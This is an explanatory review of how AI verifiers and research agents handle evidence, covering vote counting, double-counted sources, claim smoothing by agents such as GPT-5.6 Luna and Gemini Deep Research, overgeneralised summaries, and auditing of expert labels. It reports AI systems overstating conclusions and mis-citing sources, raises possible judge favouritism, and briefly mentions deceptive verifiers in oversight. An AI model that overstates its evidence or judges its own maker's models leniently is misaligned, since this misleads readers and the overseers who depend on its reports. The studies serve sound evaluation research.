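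The reason is that small studies often miss real effects. Suppose a drug works, but each study has only a 30% chance of producing a significant result. If p is that chance and k is the number of studies, the probability that more than half of them are significant is

Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i studies out of k. For five studies, the terms for 3, 4 and 5 significant results are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, which add up to about 16%. For 20 studies, the total is only about 2%. As the number of studies grows, the share with a significant result settles near 30%, so a majority becomes less and less likely. If each study had a 60% chance instead, more studies would help.

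Meta-analysis avoids this problem by combining the sizes of the effects instead of counting verdicts. If study i estimates an effect yᵢ with variance vᵢ, a simple pooled estimate is

Σ(yᵢ ÷ vᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ vᵢ)

so more precise studies count for more. A study with a 30% chance of significance has an expected test statistic of about 1.44, when it needs 1.96. Pooling k equally precise studies of the same effect multiplies the expected value by √k, to 3.2 for five studies and 6.4 for 20.

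| Number of studies | Chance that a majority are significant | Chance that the pooled result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 89% |
| 10 | 5% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 2% | Over 99.99% |

Of 20 studies, about 14 would typically find no significant benefit. A verifier would be right to pass the claim "Most studies found no significant benefit", but a reader would probably conclude that the drug does not work, even though the 20 studies together are strong evidence that it does.

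Counting can also favour an effect that probably isn't there. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a textbook section, describes three studies of the same question. Two small studies, with 50 people between them, found large effects, and one with 550 people found almost none, so the vote is two to one for an effect. If the small studies had found an average improvement of 12 points and the large one none, weighting the results by the number of people would give an improvement of 1 point.

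McKenzie and Brennan accept one kind of vote counting when better data are missing. The reviewer ignores significance, counts how many studies lean towards benefit and how many towards harm, and tests whether the split could be due to chance. In the example with the 30% chance, each study would lean towards benefit about 92% of the time, so the count would usually favour the drug. The test still needs enough studies, because five studies of a drug that did nothing would all lean the same way about 6% of the time. The method also gives a study of 20 people the same weight as one of 2,000 and does not show how large the effect is.

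Pooling study results requires an estimate and its variance from every study. It can't correct for bias in those studies, and the average can mislead if a drug helps some groups and harms others. A verifier that finds a careful meta-analysis should still usually give it more weight than its own count of abstracts. With only a count, the verifier can check the claim that "most studies found a significant benefit" but not whether the drug works.

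### Several reports of one study

Counting also assumes that each document is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose three of the four papers that support the claim about the painkiller report the same trial. Then only two trials support the claim and three contradict it, so counting trials instead of papers reverses the majority.

Language models often treat repetition as agreement. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models contradictory claims about fictional people and things, one version from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models initially tended to prefer the government agency's version. The researchers then strengthened the social media version in three ways and measured how much the models' preferences changed.

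| Change to the social media version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users give it, in two identical tables | 34 points |
| One user gives it, in the same table printed twice | 30 points |
| Two users give it, named above a single table | 6 points |

Adding a second user had little effect unless the text appeared twice, and printing the text twice without a second user had almost the full effect. Telling the models to disregard simple repetition reduced the bias but usually did not restore their original preferences. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they may have done worse than a verifier that works through the evidence.

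The evidence on paraphrases is more mixed. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. Paraphrases of a single document reversed 70–77% of the answers, while distinct documents reversed 63–68%. But when an answer changed, it took about two paraphrases on average, compared with only about one and a half distinct documents.

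Repetition seems to matter mainly when sources disagree. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small models questions about fictional events on which all the documents agreed. Extra copies and paraphrases did not significantly improve the answers, but documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, improved accuracy by 17–47%.

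Repetition can also affect a model's verdict even when the model counts sources correctly. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presented models with a single study either once or through five routes, such as a result, a conclusion and a table entry. Qwen3-8B counted the five routes as five studies. GPT-5-mini nearly always counted one study, but the extra routes changed its verdict on 24% of the claims.

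Developers could tell the verifier which reports come from the same study. The prompt in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs a medical verifier to group reports by trial number and not to count several reports of one trial as independent confirmation. As the title suggests, models can recognise that reports come from the same trial and still give them too much weight.

### How much is a second report worth?

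Counting each source once is correct for exact copies but too strict for reports that share only some of their errors. For estimates with normally distributed errors, equal variances and a correlation of ρ between every pair, k sources are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four studies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6, and no number of such studies could be worth more than 2.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out the equivalent for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. The results below are for three "yes" reports from one source, where "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand.

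| Correlation between the reports | Value in independent reports | Probability that "yes" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

In one experiment, models received three reports from each of two sources and were told to count only the earliest report from each. When the reports had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers were further from the correct probability than without it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. Following a "count once" rule perfectly therefore doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The prompts also stated how strongly the reports were correlated, which a verifier reading real documents would have to estimate.

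Another approach is to weight documents by quality. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for social media posts that scores each document from 0 to 1 for directness, match with the claim's details, reliability and factual content. It averages each document's four scores, adds up the averages for and against the claim, and provisionally accepts the side with the higher total. Text that only repeats a rumour scores low on factual content, and before accepting a claim the verifier checks that the supporting evidence does more than quote it.

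Weighted voting still allows copies of one article to outvote a higher-scoring original document. Five copies that each score 0.5 have a total of 2.5, compared with 0.9 for the original. The extra check applies only to claims that the verifier is about to accept, so copies of a mistaken rebuttal could still make it reject a true claim. CoVer's 86% accuracy on posts with conflicting notes also overstates its performance, because about 81% of the posts in that dataset are labeled "refuted". When both labels count equally, its accuracy is 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

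The way a verifier formats its sources can change how much weight each one receives. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words from one source either as one record or as four. Splitting the text increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Many search tools cut long documents into passages, so a long article could outweigh a short one simply because it is split into more pieces.

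Grouping the passages by document would fix that problem but would not show whether two documents have the same origin. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that no method can always recover the origins from the text if the same text could have come from one source or from several. For example, two papers might each report a 12% reduction in pain without naming the trial. A trial registration number would show whether they describe the same patients. Even then, whether two papers are independent depends on the claim, since they can share pain measurements but have separate data on side effects.

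## Conclusions drawn from many documents in AI research reports

Deep research agents turn dozens of documents into a few conclusions. A verifier could work out which of those documents are independent, confirm every sentence that describes a single one, and still pass a conclusion that is more confident than the documents justify together. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this fault smoothing. By their definition, an agent has smoothed a claim if three things hold:

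1. The claim is a conclusion from several pieces of evidence.
2. Some of the evidence supports at least part of it.
3. As a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

One of their examples comes from a report by GPT-5.6 Luna on models that handle both text and images. Luna concluded that building images from discrete tokens, the way language models build text, "appears more promising" than diffusion, which refines an image out of noise. Part of its evidence was a paper in which people preferred the images of a token-based model, Emu3, to those of a diffusion model, SDXL. But a table in the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower than SDXL on a standard test, and several other studies that Luna cited found diffusion or hybrid models cheaper to train.

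ConflictScore, which compares a claim with each document separately, could detect that disagreement. It would have more trouble with an overly broad claim that no document contradicts. If three trials tested a drug only in adults and a report says it works "at any age", each trial supports part of the claim and none conflicts with it.

### The five steps of SmoothScore

Singha Roy and colleagues built a program, SmoothScore, to measure how far a report's conclusions exceed the evidence it cites. GPT-5-mini carries out its first four steps and GPT-5 the last.

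1. The program extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight of them. It copies each one whole, because dropping a hedge would make the report look more careless than it was.
2. Two agents read every document that the report cites. The support agent collects quotations that back the claim. The skeptic agent collects quotations that contradict or qualify it, along with successes of rival approaches.
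3. The program lists the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss, such as cost or accuracy, and merges duplicates.
4. It files every quotation under the aspect it concerns, whichever agent found it, so that the judge can compare findings about cost with other findings about cost.
5. The judge reads the claim with the sorted quotations and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence. The last column shows how each change might alter an invented claim.

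| Score | Change needed | "The drug works better than aspirin" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The drug works better than aspirin. |
| 2 | Add a caveat | The drug works better than aspirin, although one small trial found no difference. |
| 3 | Change the scope or confidence | The drug works better than aspirin for migraine. |
| 4 | Rebalance the conclusion | The drug works better than aspirin in some trials and worse in others. |
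| 5 | Replace the conclusion | No trial has compared the drug with aspirin. |

A score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing, and a score of 4 or 5 as severe.

The judge assesses quotations against a claim's wording instead of simply counting them. One report forecast that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards would become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The agents found 61 supporting quotations and 77 opposing ones, but the claim scored only 2 because a method can become mainstream and still have limits. According to the judge's prompt, a claim's wording determines what can defeat it. One sound counterexample defeats "always works", but isolated failures don't defeat "generally works" or "can work".

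### Results for seven systems

The researchers ran seven systems on 125 open-ended questions from four test sets. The table gives each system's lowest and highest share of smoothed claims across the four test sets.

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
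| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even in the best case, more than a fifth of the main conclusions needed a change of scope or confidence. Scores of 5 were rare, apart from QUEST's 7% on one set, so most smoothed conclusions were at least partly true.

Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and usually cited the most documents. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within any one system, reports with more documents were hardly worse, so the number of documents is probably not the main cause. The researchers also noticed, but did not measure, an effect of the question being asked. When asked which of two approaches is more promising and why, agents tend to pick one and leave out the qualifications.

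### Three recurring patterns

Singha Roy and colleagues use the term "unsupported composition" for cases where an agent combines separate findings into a result that nobody has tested. One report named three techniques for making large models run faster and concluded that using them together "ensures" that a model can grow without becoming much slower. The sources showed that each technique can help in some settings, but none of them covered all three used together. Suppose each technique alone cuts running time by 30%. Together, they would cut it to about 34% of the original (0.7³) if the savings were independent, but it might stay near 70% if all three remove the same redundant work. A verifier that splits the conclusion into one claim per technique would find support for each claim without ever checking the combination.

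Scope expansion means presenting a result from one setting as if it applied generally. One report stated that models based on self-attention, which relates all parts of an input to each other, need far fewer parameters than other models and are less prone to overfitting (memorising the training data instead of learning general patterns). In the report's sources, some of these models did well with less training in particular comparisons. But they often have as many parameters as other models, and with little data they can overfit more.

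The third pattern, premature closure, is wording that treats a question as settled too early. Hospitals can train a shared model without exchanging patient records, but differences in their data make the model worse. According to one report, a new method "fundamentally resolves" this problem while "strictly preserving" privacy. The sources showed that the method reduces the problem, but that performance still falls as the hospitals' data become more different and that privacy attacks remain possible. The error is in the words "fundamentally" and "strictly", which a claim extractor could easily drop as style.

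### How far to trust the scores

To validate the judge, two of the paper's authors scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. Their scores matched exactly on 58% of the claims and were within one point on 96%. GPT-5 matched one of the two exactly on 56% and came within one point on 93%, so it agreed with that author about as well as the other author did.

But a one-point difference can matter a great deal, because a claim counts as materially smoothed at a score of 3 but not at 2. Of the claims that GPT-5 counted as materially smoothed, the first annotator agreed on 62%. Luna's share of such claims on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets, was 29% by GPT-5's scores. If the agreement rate were the same there, only about 18% would remain, plus any smoothed claims that GPT-5 had missed.

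The ranking of the systems is more secure than the percentages. Four judges gave these average scores to the claims in the validation sample:

| Judge | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four put the systems in the same order, but smoothing would look far more common with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. GPT-5's judgements also showed a wider gap between the best and worst systems than the annotator's did. They were more lenient towards Luna, which like GPT-5 is an OpenAI model, and harsher towards the other two. Some favouritism is possible, although the judges from Google and Anthropic also ranked Luna best. The validation supports the conclusion that smoothing is common and that Gemini Deep Research does more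 of it than Luna, but it doesn't show that another judge would reproduce the 29% figure.

### Summaries of a single study

A model can overstate its evidence even when it has only one document. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes:

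- A statement about the people studied becomes a statement about a whole category.
- A past result becomes a present fact, as when coffee that "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats "does not" increase them.
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

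Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of at least one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one after a plain request and after one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

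Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. The researchers suggest an effect like that of telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this explanation.

They also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models, but the difference in frequency is smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained such a conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' would, a little over twice as many.

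Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard and did not assess whether the broader conclusion was justified. They counted a change of tense alone as a broader conclusion, which some readers would consider harmless. The models they tested are now old. Claude models stayed closest to the originals in this test, but in SmoothScore's results the newer Claude models smoothed about twice as many conclusions as OpenAI's. A model's record on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

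### "The drug reduces pain"

Among the models for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown, the most common change in the summaries was to a generic sentence, such as "The drug reduces pain." A generic sentence makes a general claim about a category without giving a quantity. It can be true despite exceptions, so an albino raven does not make "Ravens are black" false.

Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) explain in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* why no single percentage can serve as the truth condition for a generic statement. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "Ducks are female" sounds false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, although fewer than 1% do.

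One proposal from formal semantics is that a generic sentence is about all normal members of a category. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) points out that this would make "Birds lay eggs" false, because male birds are normal and don't lay eggs. Defenders of the proposal reply that the sentence is only about mature female birds, but then a verifier would have to guess the relevant group for every generic it checks.

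Another theory, by Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman, treats generics like the proportional reading of "many". The share of the category with the feature must exceed a threshold θ, but the listener is unsure what θ is. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that 10%, 50% or 90% of the birds on an island have red feathers, and that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. "The birds have red feathers" then has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being true in the three cases. After hearing the sentence, the listener gives the three cases probabilities of 7%, 33% and 60%, and the average estimate rises from 50% to 71%. If half of the birds actually have red feathers, the listener now overestimates the share.

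Experiments have found that people infer a higher percentage from a general statement than they require to judge it true. In a 2010 experiment described by Cella and colleagues, some people read sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated how many had the feature. Their average answer was about 95%. Others were told that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether the sentence was true. When they judged it true, the average percentage they had been given was about 70%. When the sentences used "most", the two averages were nearly equal. In four new studies with 665 people, Cella and colleagues found the same gap for both animals and groups of people.

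Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, object to how the 2010 experiment calculated the second figure. It averaged all the percentages a person accepted, so someone who accepted 50%, 70% and 90% got an average of 70%, even though 50% was enough. The same method would give about 50% for "at least one lorch", although a single bird makes that true. Averaging could therefore have hidden a gap for "most".

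Reuter and colleagues asked people directly for the lowest percentage that would make each sentence true. They found gaps of around 10 points for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". For generics, the gap was not statistically significant in their first experiment but was in their second, which used dangerous features. A weakness of this method is that people may set a stricter minimum when asked for one than they apply in practice. The evidence still suggests that readers infer more than the writer needs to know from many kinds of general sentence, including those with a quantifier.

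It is also uncertain whether people need less evidence to accept generics about dangerous features. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) describes the hypothesis that people accept generics more readily for consequential features, as in "Sharks bite swimmers", because ignoring a danger can be harmful. If so, readers might accept "The drug causes liver failure" but reject "The drug cures migraine" even if both effects were equally common. The 2010 experiment supported the hypothesis, but Reuter and colleagues found no clear sign that people demanded less evidence for dangerous features.

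Experts read scientific generics more cautiously than other people do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each conclusion had a generic version, one in the past tense and one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied on a five-point scale. Across all groups, the generic version scored about a third of a point higher than the others. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher.

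Those differences are modest, but a researcher may still intend a generic narrowly while the public and the model that summarises the paper read it more broadly. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a single significant result, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests that" and 6% chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time.

A verifier's verdict on a generic statement depends on how it interprets the statement. Suppose that in a fair trial, 60 of 100 patients on a drug report less pain, compared with 40 of 100 on a placebo.

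| Reading of "The drug reduces pain" | Verdict from this trial |
|---|---|
| More patients in the trial improved with the drug than without it. | Supported |
| More patients of the same kind would improve with it than without it. | Supported, with a likely difference of 6 to 34 points |
| Nearly every patient who takes it improves. | Contradicted |

A verifier that uses the first reading will pass sentences that some readers understand in the third way, while one that uses the third reading will reject ordinary scientific statements. It is unclear which error ChatGPT-5 would make as a verifier, because it rated the conclusions as both broader and more credible than people did.

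### What a valid citation establishes

Many checks of research reports examine citations one at a time. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the citations of 14 models on research questions in three ways. A program checked whether the link opened, and an AI judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the pass rates for four of the models:

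| Model | Link opens | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages has learned little about whether the sentences citing them are right. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how a source can match a claim's topic without supporting the claim. Retrieval systems look for text that resembles the claim, so a search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" can return any paper that discusses the treatment and the symptom, including one that found no effect.

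A citation that passes all three tests shows only that one page supports the sentence. The other pages may disagree, the study on the page may be unsound, and the report's conclusion may be less cautious than its sources. Luna's conclusion about image tokens, for example, could pass all three tests with a citation to the human ratings of Emu3.

Failing the third test doesn't show that a sentence is false, either. The judge compares each sentence with one cited page at a time and counts missing support as a failure. Suppose one page reports that a drug works in adults and another that it works in children. "The drug works in adults and children" follows from the two pages together but fails against each one alone. Checking citations one at a time can therefore wrongly reject careful conclusions, as well as wrongly accept smoothed ones.

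As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the third test fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. That may be right, but an agent that reads more will probably also write more sentences that combine several pages, and those are likely to fail the test even when they are correct. The program also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been meant for only some of them.

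In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) separate false statements from citation faults. They examined three open-source research systems, in which several agents pass notes to each other, and compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of their sentences. In a system called AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

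"Mistakes" here include missing and incomplete citations. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the main agent, which writes the report. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were citation faults. These shares are approximate, since the automatic labels matched human ones on only 76% of 50 sentences. The low error rate for single documents may also leave out the overgeneralisations that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, because an entailment test could easily accept "The drug is effective" when the source reports one successful trial.

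### Full documents and specific instructions

One reason for smoothing may be that agents cite pages they have barely read. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and relied on search previews for the rest, typically about 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2%, but its search tool encrypts the results, so it may have received more text than the researchers could see. But QUEST opened 74% of its cited pages on the same questions and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions. It never receives a whole page, because another model reads the page and passes on only an extract chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal.

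Singha Roy and colleagues tested two remedies on 61 questions. They gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents the models had cited, instructions on how to state conclusions, or both. The instructions were to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and use conclusive language only when the sources clearly warranted it. The table shows the share of materially smoothed claims.

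| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each remedy helped somewhat on its own, and together they removed more than half of the smoothing. An agent can't state a condition it has never read and may leave out one it has, so it makes sense that both remedies help. The instructions name the faults that the judge penalises, so the models may partly have learned what to write for a good score. But the new reports were longer than the originals and contained only about a tenth fewer main conclusions, so the models did not improve simply by writing less.

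The advice itself sometimes changed too. The original report on how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones recommended that protection for important parameters be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The version with documents and instructions listed freezing as one of several workable methods. A reader who followed the original report would have ruled out a method that its own sources supported.

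These instructions worked better than the plain request for accuracy that backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but "state the conditions in which a result was shown" specifies what to do, whereas a model told "do not introduce any inaccuracies" has to work out what would count as one.

Developers can also give the evidence that SmoothScore collects to the agent that wrote the report. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports with that evidence, their scores on expert-written marking guides rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Revising with the full documents, which were five to ten times as long as the evidence, added 4.1 and 9.7 points, and revising without new material added about one point or less. The marking guides measure a report's overall quality, so these gains do not directly show that the revised conclusions were less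 smooth.

To collect evidence, both agents read every cited document once for each conclusion. At the average numbers of documents and conclusions on ResearcherBench, that comes to nearly 120 readings for a Luna report and more than 500 for a Gemini Deep Research report.

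## Expert labels as the standard for verifiers

If the gold labels used to score verifiers are wrong, a better verifier can score lower. Huang and colleagues tested how well specialists label claims from AI research reports. The specialists were right about only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims in their own fields. When they instead reviewed the verdicts and reasons of a series of AI verifiers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

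### Hidden test claims

The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, with first-author publications on the topics they checked. Each student wrote six research questions, and three deep research systems wrote reports on them. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so apparently only five students took part.

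Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid 143 whose correct labels they already knew. They expected 23 of these to pass, since they were narrow statements with a citation, and both a language model and a person had confirmed that the cited source backed them. The other 120 were real sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to contain errors, imitating mistakes that deep research systems had made in a pilot study.

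| Type of error | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Credits one finding to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two names |
| Analysing evidence | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 |
| Generalising | Perseverance was "among the factors" linked to listening scores, as were motivation and age | Perseverance was the "primary factor", and the others had little influence |

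The last example is a type of error in which a claim loses a qualifier. A simpler case would be deleting "in low-resource settings" from a claim about a method that researchers had tested only in such settings. The shortened sentence still cites the right paper and reads naturally, so a checker has to compare the claim's scope with the study's to notice the error.

The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly. This 60.8% accuracy is poor, because labelling every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. They accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors as supported. But their accuracy also depends on the unusual mix of claims, since only 27% of the unaltered claims in the test set were unsupported. If the students got all 23 supported claims right, they caught 64 of the planted errors. The same rates on an unaltered report would give an accuracy of about 87%, though the students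 would still miss nearly half of the errors.

### From labelling to auditing

In each of the next three rounds, an AI verifier judged the same claims. When it disagreed with the current label, a student compared its reasons with the existing ones and decided whether to change the label. The students did not know how good each verifier was. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1, and the other two were versions of the researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, then 90.9%.

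Huang and colleagues also recorded how people's verdicts changed. The shares match the results of the first of these rounds:

| Student at first | AI verifier | Student afterwards | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

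The students accepted 32 of the 40 corrections that would have helped them and resisted 19 of the 23 that would have misled them. The verifier alone was right on 72.7% of the claims, so the students did better than they would have by accepting all of its verdicts. On 16 claims, both the student and the verifier were wrong, and the audit fixed none of these because a shared error produces no dispute. Such an error can be found only when a later verifier disagrees.

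This is encouraging for scalable oversight. People may be better at judging a dispute than at finding errors on their own, because a dispute shows them where to look and gives them evidence to compare. Proposals in which two strong models argue before a weaker judge rely on the same idea.

However, the experiment had no control group that rechecked the claims without AI. The later rounds added about half as much time as the students had spent on the first, and some students would probably have caught more errors in that time without AI. The planted errors also had clear answers, and the verifiers were not deceptive. A verifier that produced skilful arguments for false verdicts would be a harder test.

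Auditing took less work than labelling from scratch. The number of claims students had to review fell from 621 in the first round to 361, 247 and 182 in the later ones. Huang and colleagues calculated from their records that reviewing a random three-quarters of the disputes would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost as good as reviewing them all, while reviewing a quarter would have given 76.2%.

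### Opposite errors and their cost

The researchers then scored verifiers against the revised labels, merging "contradicted" and "undetermined" into "unsupported". Four systems that judge claims mainly from search snippets, including SAFE and VeriScore, were 52–59% accurate. About 61% of the test claims were supported, so labeling every claim "supported" would have been more accurate than using any of the four. DeepFact-Eval was 83% accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5.

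The table separates the two kinds of error. Huang and colleagues do not report the third column, but it can be calculated from their accuracy, precision and recall figures.

| Verifier | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 41% | about 20% | Negligible |
| VeriScore | 37% | about 23% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 99% | about 78% | $0.18 |
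| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 88% | about 23% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 89% | about 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 92% | about 20% | Not given |

Snippet-based systems mostly err by rejecting true claims. The evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a paper, and these systems tend to label a claim unsupported when no single snippet matches it. The scoring rule made this worse because the systems check atomic claims, and the researchers failed a whole sentence if any claim in it failed. A verifier that correctly passes 80% of true claims would pass a true sentence containing four claims only 41% of the time, if its errors were independent.

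By contrast, GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, reads more, but it often accepts sources that cover the right topic without supporting the claim. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

DeepFact-Eval passed about as many unsupported claims as SAFE and VeriScore, so its advantage over them comes almost entirely from rejecting fewer supported ones. The cheaper version, which checks related claims together, passes nearly twice as many unsupported claims as the full version. If the purpose is to catch errors, that matters more than its seven-point loss of accuracy, which Huang and colleagues describe as minor. Checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350 with the full version and about $63 with the cheaper one.

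### Do the labels drift towards the AI?

DeepFact-Eval proposed changes to the labels in two of the three auditing rounds, and the researchers then scored it against the resulting labels. If the students gradually adopted its standards, such as how much evidence it requires for a broad claim, its score would rise without its verdicts becoming more accurate.

The students' rising accuracy on the hidden claims is some evidence against this. It shows real improvement, because the correct answers to those claims did not depend on the AI's proposals. But the hidden claims were either narrow facts or planted errors, and drift is more likely on claims that call for judgement. For example, one report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling in changing conditions, and the final label was "inconclusive" because recent reviews had not established this. The labels could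 come to reflect a more lenient or stricter standard for "most promising" without any change in accuracy on the hidden claims.

A month later, the students repeated 92.7% of their verdicts on the other claims. This shows that they were consistent, but not that they judged independently, because they could see the AI verifiers' verdicts and reasons while rechecking the claims.

Auditing can also make an accurate set of labels worse. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 labels, of which 95% are correct, and a new verifier is right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels. Auditors who accepted good and bad corrections at the rates in the table above would fix about 34 labels and spoil about 25. If 97% of the labels had been correct initially, they would fix about 20 and still spoil about 25.

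As a safeguard, Huang and colleagues plan to open an audit only when a new verifier does better on the hidden claims than the current labels do. They plan to use AI auditors for most future updates, so they will keep checking accuracy on the hidden claims and will bring back experts once the updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. Every release will have a version number and a list of changes, so that researchers can compare verifiers on the same labels.

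These precautions are sensible, but the expert review would be more convincing if the experts judged a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's reasons. The sample should include claims on which the AI and the label agree.

In their tests on older datasets, the researchers also examined only disagreements. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. In 12 cases, SciFact's evidence did not justify its label. For the other 17, experts compared SciFact's reasons with the agent's without knowing which was which. They preferred SciFact's in six cases and the agent's in four, and could not decide in seven. Huang and colleagues estimate from this that the agent's true accuracy was 94.7% instead of 84.6%. The estimate counts all 12 unjustified labels in the agent's favour, although poor evidence for a label does not make the opposite verdict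 right. It also assumes that every label the agent agreed with was correct.

### Wrong labels and legitimate disagreement

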